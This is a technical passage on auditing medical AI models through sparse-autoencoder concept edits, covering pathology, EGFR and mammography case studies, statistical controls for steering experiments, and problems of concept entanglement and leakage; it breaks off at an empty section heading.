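The team compared the curve with one for concepts removed in random order. The value of this comparison depends on which concepts the random ones were drawn from. Five concepts drawn from the whole dictionary would include an active one less than 0.4% of the time, so the random-order curve would stay flat at first even if the team's ranking were poor. Drawing five from the 30 active concepts would be a fair test, because the draw would include at least one of the top five about 63% of the time. The team reports that the order was random but not which of these sets it used.

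If the random order covers the active concepts, both curves must end at the same place, because removing all 30 concepts gives every tile the same embedding and so the same output, $f(0)$. A curve that reaches 100% at the right-hand edge shows only that this baseline is "normal". The useful measure is how much earlier the ranked curve rises than the random one.

What the 80% means depends on which importance score set the order of removal. The preprint describes a score for each sample and an average over all samples, but doesn't specify which one was used. If removing the same five concepts reversed 80% of the calls, an auditor could list them and say that the model depends on them. If each sample had its own top five, the result would mean that each call depends on a few concepts, which might differ from one tile to the next.

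The 1,000 samples are presumably tiles or repeated tests of the same slides, because a dataset of 400 slides can't supply 1,000 different ones. If they are single tiles, the experiment didn't involve the weighting of tiles, because a tile on its own always has a weight of 1. Reversing the call for one tile also doesn't reverse the call for a slide that contains many other tumour tiles. The uncertainty may also be larger than it looks. With 1,000 independent samples, a proportion of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the samples were 20 tiles from each of 50 slides, with a correlation of 0.3 within slides, the margin would be about 6.4 percentage points.

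An auditor should also report the fall in the logit, because a tiny push changes a sample at 51% to "normal" but not one at 99.9%.

### What the tumour concepts represent

The most influential concept was reassuring because it matched standard signs of metastasis. Its top tiles showed cords and sheets of large tumour cells with enlarged nuclei, and raising its activation made Emb2Img generate more of these features.

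The second concept was less clear-cut. Its tiles showed tumour cells mixed with lymphocytes, which are normal in a lymph node, and both increased when the team raised the concept's activation. An auditor can't tell from editing this concept alone whether the model responds to the tumour cells, the lymphocytes or the two side by side.

The team checked both names against gene expression, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the images. They used measurements of gene activity at 18,582 spots in tissue samples from four patients. The first concept correlated most strongly with *PIGR*, a gene involved in transporting antibodies across epithelial tissue ($r$ = 0.49). The second correlated strongly with *MS4A1*, a marker of lymphocytes called B cells, and with genes that earlier work had linked to breast cancer. This supports reading the second concept as a mixture. However, the spots came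 from only four patients, so the correlations could be quite different in others.

### EGFR: a model's cue and a possible biomarker

The second audit was of a model that predicts EGFR mutations in lung cancer from ordinary stained slides. Doctors need the mutation status to identify patients who may benefit from a class of targeted drugs. Pathologists can't readily see the mutation on a slide, so this model's cues were of more interest than the tumour detector's.

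The model's two highest-ranked concepts were both for "hobnailing", the bulging tumour cells described earlier. Their correlations with mutation status in 530 patients were $r$ = 0.189 (95% confidence interval about 0.11 to 0.27) and $r$ = 0.330 (about 0.25 to 0.40). If 15% of patients have the mutation and the activations follow a normal distribution, the stronger concept alone would have an AUC of about 0.76, which is useful but well below the 0.861 of the EGFR model from Campanella and colleagues.

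The ranking, rather than the correlations, supports the claim that the model relies on hobnailing. This evidence is only moderately strong, because the team reported a removal experiment for the tumour detector but not for this model. They did raise each hobnailing concept, but to see its effect on the pictures rather than on the prediction. Raising the first concept increased both the hobnailed glands and the surrounding connective tissue, while raising the second mostly changed the cells lining the glands. To test reliance directly, an auditor would remove both concepts from every tile of slides held out from training and measure how far the mutation logit falls.

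The correlations are evidence that hobnailing is a biomarker, a feature that indicates the mutation in patients whether or not any model uses it. But they aren't independent confirmation, because the team trained the model on lung cancer patients from TCGA, picked out the concepts that drove its predictions, and then measured the correlations in the same cohort. A concept that helped the model fit those patients' mutation results is likely to correlate with the same results, even if part of the relationship doesn't hold outside that cohort.

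Some independent evidence linking hobnailing to EGFR mutations predates PICASSO. *Relationship between histopathologic characteristics and epidermal growth factor receptor mutation* (2015), a Chinese study of 72 surgically removed lung tumours, found the mutation associated with the hobnail cell type by examining the cells themselves, without a model. This makes the biomarker more credible but weakens Kim and colleagues' claim that it was previously unrecognised.

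A passive audit of a different EGFR model shows how hard it is to establish what a model relies on by observation alone. Pao, Biggs and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting EGFR mutational status from pathology images using a real-world dataset*, trained a model on slides from 2,099 patients and had pathologists review the 25 most heavily weighted tiles from each of 49 slide samples. Samples in which hobnail or columnar cells were the most common type were more than 1.5 times as likely to get a "mutant" prediction as a "normal gene" one, but the trend was not statistically significant. Hobnail cells with fibrosis were typical of mutant predictions, and hobnail cells with inflammation were typical of normal ones. The model might have used hobnailing only in combination with other findings, or it might have ignored hobnailing and responded to the inflammation. The review couldn't distinguish between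 these possibilities, but the four-run interaction test could if the auditor had concepts for both hobnailing and inflammation.

### Simulated lymphocyte therapy

The third experiment used a model that predicts survival in breast cancer. In lymphocyte therapy, doctors take immune cells from a patient's tumour, multiply them in a laboratory and return them to the patient. Kim and colleagues imitated the effect of this therapy by raising the activations of lymphocyte concepts in the tumour regions of each slide.

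To find these concepts, they used 100,000 tiles that a separate lymphocyte detector had labelled. They trained a classifier to predict the labels from the concept activations, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, and kept the sparsest version with an AUC above 0.9. They then raised the activation of each remaining concept and checked in Emb2Img that lymphocytes appeared. This visual check was important because 97,754 of the tiles were labelled positive and only 2,246 negative.

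The team raised ten lymphocyte concepts according to the preprint's main text, but five according to its methods section. The number affects the size of the edit. If the concept directions have equal length and are at right angles to each other, raising ten concepts by the same amount each moves the embedding about 41% further than raising five.

In the methods section, the team also describes raising the activations "up to 10". An auditor repeating the experiment should compare this with the values found in real tissue. Adding five concepts to a tile that already has 30 active gives it 35, more than the encoder would ever activate for a real tile.

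The survival model had a concordance index of 0.705, meaning it put two patients in the right order of survival about 70% of the time. The team ran it on the original and edited slides of 76 test patients, and the predicted risk was significantly lower for the edited slides (reported as $U$ = 3,827, $p$ = 4.35 × 10⁻³¹).

These two numbers are not compatible. The Mann–Whitney test compares every original slide with every edited one, which makes 76 × 76 = 5,776 pairs, and $U$ counts the pairs in which one group scores higher. If the edit made no difference, $U$ would average 2,888, with a standard deviation of

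$$\sqrt{\frac{76 \times 76 \times 153}{12}} \approx 271$$

A value of 3,827 is therefore (3,827 − 2,888)/271 ≈ 3.46 standard deviations above the average, which gives a two-sided $p$ of about 5 × 10⁻⁴. Under the same approximation, even complete separation of the two groups would lower $p$ only to about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The 76 can't be the total for both groups either, because 38 slides in each would limit $U$ to 1,444.

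A $p$ of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is still significant, so the correction doesn't reverse the finding, but it does change how large the effect appears. In about 66% of the pairs, the original slide has the higher predicted risk. If predicted risks are normally distributed and every patient's fell by the same amount, the drop would be about 0.6 of the standard deviation between patients.

The Mann–Whitney test was also the wrong choice, because it treats the two groups as if they came from different patients, when each edited slide is paired with its own original. The 66% could come from a moderate fall in every patient's score, or from a large fall in some and a rise in others. An auditor should subtract each patient's original score from the edited one, and report the median difference, a confidence interval, and how many patients' scores fell. The usual test for paired data is the Wilcoxon signed-rank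 test, which might well give a smaller $p$ than 5 × 10⁻⁴ because differences between patients would no longer obscure the effect.

With a correct test, the experiment would show how much the survival model's predictions depend on the edit. To attribute the fall to lymphocytes in particular, the auditor would also have to raise unrelated concepts by the same amount and find a smaller change. Any conclusion about the therapy would need evidence from treated patients.

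### Switching features on and off in mammography

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) ran a similar audit on Mammo-CLIP, a foundation model for mammograms, and added a test that the PICASSO tumour audit lacks. The dataset contained about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, and the downstream models predicted whether an image showed a mass or a suspicious calcification.

The sparse autoencoder describes each position in the image separately. Nakka ranked its features by their average activation in images with the finding, and again in images without it, then combined the top $k$ from each list into one set. Let $m$ be a list with 1 for each feature in the set and 0 for every other, and let $\odot$ mean multiplying entry by entry. The two interventions are

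$$\tilde c_{\text{keep}} = c \odot m \qquad\qquad \tilde c_{\text{remove}} = c \odot (1 - m)$$

The first keeps only the top features and the second removes only those. Keeping as few as 10 from each list nearly restored the original AUC in several of the tests. Removing more than 10 made the AUC drop sharply. These results show that a small set of features is nearly enough for the model's accuracy, and that the thousands of other features can't fully replace that set. Removing features alone, as PICASSO does, can't show that the small set is nearly enough.

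| | PICASSO tumour audit | Mammo-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 40,960 | 16,384 |
| How it keeps features sparse | At most 30 active per tile | Penalty on total activation |
| Ranking | Integrated Gradients | Average activation in each class |
| Intervention | Remove the top features | Remove the top features, or keep only those |
| Outcome | Proportion of tumour calls reversed | AUC |
| Comparison | Removal in random order | Unedited model |

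Ranking by average activation is simpler than Integrated Gradients but reveals less about the model, because a feature can be very active without affecting the output. Feature 15699, for example, responded to the image background and was consistently active whether or not a calcification was present. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on irrelevant features, but the group interventions don't isolate this feature. Switching off feature 15699 by itself would show whether the model relies on it.

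Using AUC as the outcome can also hide an effect, because AUC depends only on the order of the cases. If removing a background feature lowered every patient's logit by 2, the AUC would stay the same, but a predicted cancer risk of 50% would fall to 12%. A hospital that uses a fixed threshold would miss cancers it used to catch. PICASSO's count of reversed calls would detect this, and it doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis. Unlike the count, AUC shows whether the removed features were helping the model get the right answer. An auditor with labelled cases can report both.

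Nakka also trained only one dictionary, on the model fine-tuned to detect calcifications, and reused it for the other models. Rebuilding the features lowered the AUC by less than 2% in every case, so the dictionary kept most of what the mass detectors needed. It may still lack features for signs of a mass that don't help detect calcifications.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Write down the question, the output to measure and the smallest effect that would matter. Choose test patients whom the developer did not use to train the downstream model.

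2. Extract embeddings with the same version of the foundation model that the product uses. Run them through the downstream model without changes and confirm that the outputs match the product's.

3. Train or obtain a dictionary for that foundation model. Rebuild each embedding, report the variance explained, and list the cases in which rebuilding alone changes the decision.

4. If the concept is already known, find its features with a small set of labelled cases. If not, rank the active concepts with Integrated Gradients, check that the shares add up to $f(c) - f(0)$, and record $f(0)$.

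5. Name the leading concepts from their top images, similar images that lack the finding, and drawings of the edited embedding. Ask a clinician who hasn't heard the proposed names to describe them.

6. Fix the edit before looking at its effect on the output. State which features change, in which tiles, and to what values. When raising a concept, stay within the range found in real cases.

7. Add the decoded difference to the original embedding and run the downstream model. Repeat with the replacement formula, using the rebuilt embedding as the starting point, and investigate any large disagreement.

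8. Remove the leading concepts one after another and plot the ablation curve. Plot a second curve for random orders of the concepts active in the same case. Then keep only the leading concepts and see how much of the original output returns.

9. Calculate the change in logit for each patient. Report the median, the spread and the number of reversed decisions, with confidence intervals from resampling whole patients and a paired test if a $p$-value is needed.

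10. Publish the feature numbers, edit values, write-back formula and sample sizes along with the results, so that another team can repeat the edit and recalculate the statistics.

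## Controls that show whether the named concept caused the change

Suppose an auditor raises a "pleural effusion" activation and the predicted risk of heart failure rises. The effusion concept may be responsible, but any activation change of that size might have had the same effect, or the vector might mostly represent bedside X-ray machines. A control repeats the intervention with one thing changed, so the auditor can test one alternative explanation at a time.

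| Control | Rival explanation | Result if the concept is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Any disturbance this large changes the output | Much smaller effect |
| A wrong but related concept | Any clinical concept would do | Little effect, or the opposite one |
| Labels shuffled before learning the concept | The learning procedure finds an effective direction in any grouping of cases | Little effect |
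| A direction that pushes the output directly | The vector encodes the answer, not the finding | The two directions differ, and so do their effects |
| Reversed sign | The push damages the model in a way that happens to favour this output | Opposite effect |
| A range of strengths | The effect is an accident of one setting | Effect grows with strength, at least at first |

### Random directions

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the concept vector. Changing activations along a random direction therefore shows how much a change almost unrelated to the concept affects the output, and it often has some effect. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to stop a general language model from agreeing with users' mistakes, and random directions produced 26.5% of that vector's effect on average. In *Narrative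 Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths.

One random direction can help or harm by luck, so an auditor needs many. If $B$ random directions are tried and $k$ of them do at least as well as the concept, then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

With 100 directions, $p$ can't fall below about 0.01, however large the concept's effect is.

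Two vectors of the same length, the usual meaning of "equal size", can disturb a model very differently if one of them has little or no effect on later layers. Instead of matching lengths, Luo and colleagues adjust the strength of each direction until they all change the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. This suits language models and classifiers with many outputs. A tumour detector with one output has no unrelated answers to compare, so equal length is the practical choice.

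Random control features from a sparse autoencoder should have activations similar to those of the chosen features. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) matched their control features this way in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, when they compared how medical and other features respond to a change in the question's format. A random control can overturn a promising result, as in the triage study by Basu and colleagues, where random concepts did as well as the chosen ones.

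Activation patching needs the same control. It replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML in 2026, applies patching to a model trained on hospital records and reports measurable effects on later features that appear to be built from the patched ones. Almost any patch has some measurable effect downstream, so the useful comparison is with the effect of an equally large patch to an unrelated feature.

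### Wrong concepts and shuffled labels

A vector can have a larger effect than every random direction and still not be specific to its concept. In a Qwen language model tested in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction and 0.665 for the vector for a different task. An auditor who ran only the random control would have wrongly concluded that the first vector was specific to its task.

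The wrong concept should resemble the right one in everything except its relevance to the output. For effusion in a heart failure model, a healed rib fracture would be a better control than pulmonary edema, because edema is also evidence of heart failure. If the model has an output for each finding, the auditor can use a stricter test from *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026). In that test, the vector for "Paris" must raise the probability of Paris relative to Tokyo, the vector for "Tokyo" must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither.

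Shuffling the labels tests the procedure that produced the vector. The auditor assigns "effusion" and "no effusion" to the training films at random, learns a new vector the same way, and intervenes with it.

A control that reverses a random half of the matched pairs can be harder to pass than it looks. If the two members of every pair differ by nearly the same vector, the reversal makes the differences almost cancel. But the auditor then scales the small remainder up to full length, which gives a vector along nearly the same line as the original, pointing either the same way or the opposite way.

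Luo and colleagues found that about a quarter of their 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. Four shuffled vectors, all with a similarity above 0.8, had a larger effect than the original. The original therefore failed this control at the team's threshold of 0.01, with an adjusted $p$ of 0.016. This failure is hard to interpret because some of the shuffled vectors were close copies of the concept vector. Adding more pairs doesn't necessarily help, so an auditor should report the similarities along with the result.

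### Output, sign and strength

A language model converts its final internal state into word probabilities using a fixed vector for each word. A supposed "pneumonia" concept vector might be little more than the vector for the word "pneumonia". To check, the auditor measures how similar the two vectors are and repeats the intervention with the word's vector.

This control is most important in late layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested 24 families of simple concepts on five models. Interventions worked best for concepts that the model's output layer could already read from an intermediate state, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. A vector may therefore work partly because it is close to the direction for the answer itself. The control is of little use with a linear downstream model, because pushing along the classifier's weights always has the largest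 possible effect for a vector of a given length.

Reversing a vector's sign tests whether the effect depends on the vector's direction. The vector in *SteerCheck* raised its score by 4.23, and the exact reverse lowered the score by 3.90. General damage to the model would not normally produce these opposite changes.

Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, made this test central to an audit of its own model. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026) learned vectors for 41 findings on chest and musculoskeletal X-rays. For each finding, they took cases without it, added or subtracted its vector, and measured the logit of the first token of the finding's name. They scaled the vector to be as long as the model's average internal state, or twice as long when adding it.

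For 19 findings, subtracting the vector lowered the logit and adding it raised the logit at both strengths. For 21, the logit fell whether the vector was added or subtracted. Subtracting "atelectasis", for example, lowered its logit by 4.4, and adding it lowered the logit by 7.4. The logit for pneumonia rose at the lower strength and fell at the higher one. The developers call the vectors for these last 22 findings dependable for detecting and suppressing a finding, but a simpler explanation may be that a change as large as the internal state itself disrupts the model enough to make any particular word less likely.

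Mall and colleagues report no tests of random directions, which would help show whether the named concept caused the change. Such tests would also put the 19 successes in context. In a linear model, reversing any direction reverses its effect, so half of all random directions would pass the same test. Some of the effects are large, such as −10.1 and +11.4 for soft tissue swelling, and may well exceed what random directions produce. Because the output is the finding's own name, the audit also needed a control for pushing that word directly.

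Testing a concept change at several strengths shows whether its effect builds up in an orderly way. In language models, the effect often rises, peaks and then falls as stronger changes degrade the output. Auditors should state strength relative to the size of the model's internal state, because Wu, Zhao and Chen found that the same raw setting displaced the state by 12% to 27% across models of different sizes. Larger models appeared easier to steer when the study used raw units, one fixed layer and a simple outcome measure, but correcting any one of those choices removed the trend.

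### Selection, multiple tests and patients

An auditor who tries many layers and strengths and reports the best result will find an effect even where none exists. Suppose a concept does nothing, and the auditor tries five strengths at each of 36 layers. If the 180 estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 0.01, the largest will average about 0.027. To avoid this bias, the auditor can choose the layer and strength on one set of patients, then report the effect of that same choice on another set.

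Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, followed this procedure with four language models and seven behaviours. Effect sizes were similarly ranked in the two sets of data, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but limits on side effects were less reliable. Raj chose settings that appeared to lower scores on each of three general ability tests by at most one percentage point. On new data, only 37.5% of these settings still had a clear effect and stayed within that limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. The test was strict because the worst-case end of each confidence interval had to stay within the limit. An auditor who claims that an edit leaves other outputs unchanged should still check that claim on new patients.

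Testing many concepts also makes false findings more likely. Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction, but with more power. It compares the smallest of $m$ $p$-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first $p$-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected proportion of false findings among those reported. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest $p$-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and reports the concepts with the $k$ smallest $p$-values as findings.

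With 17 concepts and smallest $p$-values of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008, only the first is significant under Holm's method, while all three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, provided the other $p$-values are large. Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient and suits a shortlist for further testing, while Holm's method suits a claim that a product relies on a shortcut. The choice can decide whether a borderline effect counts as significant. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* reports two effects whose 95% confidence intervals excluded zero but whose Holm-adjusted $p$-values were 0.055.

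Correcting for multiple comparisons also requires more random directions. The auditor needs at least 339 for the best of 17 concepts to pass at a threshold of 0.05/17.

The unit of analysis remains the patient, not the model run. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave each model 60 triage cases with the answer options in 23 orders, which made 1,380 prompts. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the 60 cases rather than the prompts. All of a patient's records should also stay on the same side of the split between data used to make choices and data used to report results.

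### A full case: diagnoses in discharge notes

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, ran most of these controls on 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They used 8,617 hospital discharge notes, each labelled with the main diagnosis code that a professional coder had assigned, and grouped the codes into 17 ICD-9 chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease.

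For each chapter $C$, they averaged the sparse autoencoder activations $c$ over notes inside and outside the chapter, and decoded the difference into a vector:

$$v_C = W_D\,(\bar c_{\text{inside}} - \bar c_{\text{outside}})$$

The model then read a note and chose one of 17 lettered chapters. The team added the vector for the note's correct chapter at the last position of the prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct letter changed. They chose the layer and strength on half of the notes and reported results on the other half. Because they chose the vector using the correct chapter, a gain means that the model responds to the vector, not that it has improved at diagnosis.

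For Qwen3-8B-Base, the average probability of the correct letter rose by 0.0685 (95% confidence interval 0.0652 to 0.0719), from 0.376 to about 0.445. After subtracting the effect of random directions, 0.044 remained. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about 64% of the gain came from the chapter and 36% from the disturbance that random directions also cause. The split is approximate because the team measured the 0.044 at a setting chosen earlier, at most a few layers away.

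The narrow interval also understates the uncertainty in the random baseline, because it reflects variation between notes, while the baseline comes from four random seeds. If each seed supplied one direction, the smallest possible $p$-value would be 1/5.

The other models show why an audit should report the gain and the random effect separately.

| Model | Baseline probability | Gain with true chapter | Effect of random directions | Difference |
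|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | +0.0692 | −0.025 | +0.094 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 0.099 | +0.0058 | −0.035 | +0.041 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 0.321 | +0.0015 | −0.032 | +0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | +0.0014 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 0.483 | +0.0057 | +0.009 | −0.003 |

Gemma-3-4B-pt has nearly the same difference as Qwen3-8B-Base, but its gain is less than a tenth as large. Most of its difference comes from the harm that random directions did. This is evidence that the chapter vector disrupts the model less than a random direction does, which is weaker than evidence that the vector helps. For both 27B models in the table, the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. For MedGemma-4B-it, random directions did slightly better than the true chapter. The team attributes this to the dictionary, which came from the model's parent, but testing that explanation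 would require a dictionary trained on MedGemma itself.

The other controls support the team's claim to varying degrees. Negative strengths lowered the probability of the correct letter. The chapter vectors were almost at right angles to the answer-letter vectors (a cosine of 0.003 in Qwen3-8B-Base), and pushing the letters directly did not reproduce the effect. The team gives no figures for the shuffled-label control, or for the wrong-chapter control on this task. They say the effect rose and then fell with increasing strength on every model, but seven of the 11 did best at the highest strength tested, so those models showed no fall at the chosen layer.

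The published materials also contain errors. The chapter counts add up to 9,217, not 8,617. The main text describes a split by patient, but an appendix describes a split by note. In the printed prompt, the chapter names don't match their code ranges from the seventh option on. For example, codes 390–459 are labeled "sense organs" but cover circulatory disease. If the answer key followed the codes, the "correct" letter for a heart attack would be the one marked "sense organs". The comparison with random directions would still be valid because both use the same key, but the baselines and gains would be hard to interpret.

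### Where to intervene

The chapters were about equally readable at all depths of the models, but the effect of intervening varied with depth. In Qwen3-8B-Base, going from the weakest to the strongest intervention changed the probability of the correct letter by 0.022 at some layers and by 0.283 at others where the chapters were just as readable. The largest gain anywhere was about 0.07, so most of the 0.283 change must come from interventions that lowered the probability.

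A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where to intervene, and an auditor who tries only one layer may wrongly conclude that the model ignores a concept. General rules about depth don't help much either, because the best layers were 60–85% of the way through the Qwen models but among the first dozen in every Gemma model. The auditor should scan the layers on the selection patients, compare the concept with random directions at each one, and use the best setting on the reporting patients. Choosing a layer is mainly an issue for language and multimodal models, which have no separate downstream model.

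### Written diagnoses and clinicians' preferences

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also applied the activation change while three of the models wrote free-text diagnoses for 1,624 held-out notes. The proportion naming the correct chapter rose by 1.1, 2.3 and 1.2 percentage points ($p$ = 0.047, 0.001 and 0.080). In all three models, this proportion was highest with the true chapter's direction, lower with random directions and lowest with the wrong chapter's direction.

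These net gains are small. For Qwen3-8B-Base, 74 answers changed and the number of correct answers rose by about 18, which implies roughly 46 corrections and 28 new errors. The team suggests that a hospital could choose the vector from the department where the model is used. But the experiment used each note's true chapter, which may not match the department, as when a patient on a cardiology ward has pneumonia.

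The team also found a false null result by counting changed answers. A push strong enough to work on a Qwen model changed only 13 answers in Gemma-3-4B-it, against 12 for a random direction, because Gemma's internal states are much larger. After the team scaled the push to suit Gemma, 118 answers changed.

Finally, the team tested whether clinicians prefer answers written while the relevant concept is more active. Qwen3.5-27B answered orthopaedic questions with no assigned role, as a matching specialist and as a specialist in another field. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the answers without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the answer with the higher musculoskeletal activation 55.7% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. In the quarter of comparisons with the largest differences in activation, the figure was 76% (38 of 50).

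This study is observational because nobody changed an activation. The role assigned to the model could have affected both the musculoskeletal activation and the judgements. When told to act as a haematologist, the model brought up irrelevant blood disorders, which would lower that activation and make an orthopaedic surgeon like the answer less. The $p$-value of 0.0003 for the 76% was also calculated as if the judgements were independent, but two people made all 228 judgements, including ties, on 38 cases.

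### Stability under retraining

All of these controls can succeed on one trained model and fail on the next. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network five times to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. They used TCAV to test three concepts (irregular timing, abnormal beats and closeness to a change of rhythm) at three depths in the network.

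They report that three of the nine results replicated in all five models, four reversed direction in at least one, and two were inconclusive. But by their own rule, a result replicates only if it is significant in every model, and one of the three was not significant in the original. Applying that rule gives two replications, both at the earliest depth, and three inconclusive results.

The comparison across models is sound, but TCAV uses gradients and ignores the size of an effect, so some reversals may involve tiny effects. The significance tests compare 200 resampled vectors within each model, which can make small differences significant, and the data come from only 84 recordings. Larger interventions might be more stable.

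Concept vectors can also depend on the dictionary, but they don't always. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new dictionary for one medical model, its chapter vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with those from the borrowed dictionary.

A reversal after retraining doesn't invalidate the audit of the original model, because a hospital uses one particular set of weights. But the auditor can't assume the result applies to the vendor's next version, even if the architecture, training data and accuracy are the same. The frozen vectors may not fit the new model either, so the auditor should relearn them and repeat the intervention and its controls.

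## When an intervention changes more or less than the concept

An intervention can pass the random-direction and wrong-concept controls and still mislead the auditor, because those controls only compare effects on the output. Inside the model, the intervention may also have changed another concept, or left much of the named concept in place.

### Entanglement

Suppose an auditor finds a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to tissue folds. Its decoder direction has length 1 and points 0.8 along a fold axis and 0.6 along a tumour axis at right angles to it. The downstream model is linear, with a weight of 0 on the fold axis and 2 on the tumour axis. Removing one unit of the feature changes the logit by

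$$-(0.8 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 2) = -1.2$$

which lowers a tumour probability of 50% to 23%. The auditor concludes that the model treats folds as evidence of tumour. But the model ignores folds, and the edit lowered the logit by removing some of the tumour signal.

Comparing the edit with random directions would not reveal the mistake. In an embedding of 1,280 numbers, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.03 on any one axis, so it would move this logit by about 0.06. Reversing the edit would not reveal the mistake either, because it would raise the logit by 1.2, as a real fold effect would.

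Entanglement can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the model gave the fold axis a weight of −1.5, so that folds made it miss tumours. Removing the feature would then change the logit by −(0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 2) = 0.

The auditor can detect entanglement by measuring concepts that the edit should not have changed. In this example, the output of a separate tumour probe would fall by 0.6 while that of the fold probe fell by 0.8. The auditor should train the tumour probe on tiles in which folds are equally common in tumour and normal tissue, or it may also mix the two concepts. Pictures generated from the edited embedding can also help reveal entanglement, as they did with the mixed lymphocyte and tumour concept in the PICASSO audit.

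The best remedy is to hold the tumour reading fixed while lowering the fold reading, using the probe-based search from Laguna and colleagues. With a linear model, the auditor can also compare two fold features that contain different mixtures. Suppose another one decodes to 0.9 on the fold axis and 0.1 on the tumour axis, and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2. Writing $a$ for the fold weight and $b$ for the tumour weight,

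$$0.8a + 0.6b = 1.2, \qquad 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.2$$

which gives $a = 0$ and $b = 2$. The calculation fails if the features also contain a concept that nobody has measured.

Two vectors for the same concept can give different results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their dictionary-based chapter vectors with the plain difference between average internal states inside and outside each chapter in a study of discharge notes. At a strength of 30 in Qwen3-8B-Base, the dictionary vectors raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.038, while the plain ones lowered it by 0.005. The team suggests that a plain average also picks up whatever accompanies the diagnosis. This is plausible, but they didn't identify the extra components.

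### Leakage

Concept bottleneck models have a related problem. Suppose a model gives patients without a pleural effusion an effusion score of 0.02 if they are healthy and 0.12 if they have heart failure. Both scores mean "no effusion", but the second stage can learn to predict heart failure whenever the score exceeds 0.05. If an auditor sets the score to 0 for a patient who has heart failure but no effusion, the model stops predicting heart failure. The auditor would conclude that the model relies on effusions, even though the patient never had one.

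*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label $y$ that the scores $\hat c$ add to the yes-or-no concepts $c$:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. If half of the patients without an effusion have heart failure, the uncertainty about their label is 1 bit. In the example, the score removes all of it, so the leakage in this group is 1 bit.

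*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits. The concepts were "is 4" and "is 5", and the "is 4" score roughly preserved the main direction in which the images varied. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even among digits that are not 4, the score can help a classifier tell odd from even. Adding more irrelevant concepts increased the leakage. None of the three remedies tested fully prevented it: training the two stages one after the other, adding unlabelled concepts to absorb the extra information, and making the concepts uncorrelated.

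A concept's score can also carry information about a different concept. In a small example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a model trained with little weight on concept accuracy produced scores for one concept that strongly predicted both the label and the other concept. Editing an "effusion" score in such a model may erase information about edema. The edit may also change too little, because the model may infer effusion from its edema score and not respond when the auditor changes the effusion score.

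Two checks can help detect leakage, which accuracy doesn't reveal. The auditor can set a concept to the value it already has in the patient, as in the heart failure example, and see whether the output changes more than the model's uncertainty about the concept would explain. The auditor can also try to predict the label from concepts that should be irrelevant. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) turns this into a measure. It orders the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, then trains classifiers on growing sets of them. If the model's concept scores predict the label better than the true concept values do, the difference indicates leakage.

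Passing only yes-or-no concepts to the second stage removes the extra information in the scores but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this loss of accuracy is often too great. Concept lists are rarely complete, so a model restricted to them can't learn everything relevant to the task. The paper calls leakage "benign" if the extra information covers what the list omits and stays separate from the part of the representation that an intervention changes.

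The main evidence comes from a bird classification task with only 22 concepts. One model had 500 additional unlabelled activations and was trained with an extra penalty for errors made after all the concepts were set to their true values. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model with minimal leakage, and responded well to corrected concepts. For each bird species, an average of 4.3 of its five largest weights matched those of the low-leakage model, about the same overlap as between two training runs of the low-leakage model. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0, and some leaky models hardly responded to interventions.

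This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to make interventions useless. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because the 26-point gain in accuracy must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts, and that information could include a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general, which an auditor can't do. The separation is still useful because it lets the auditor change the named part without erasing the rest.

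### Splitting, incomplete removal and redundancy

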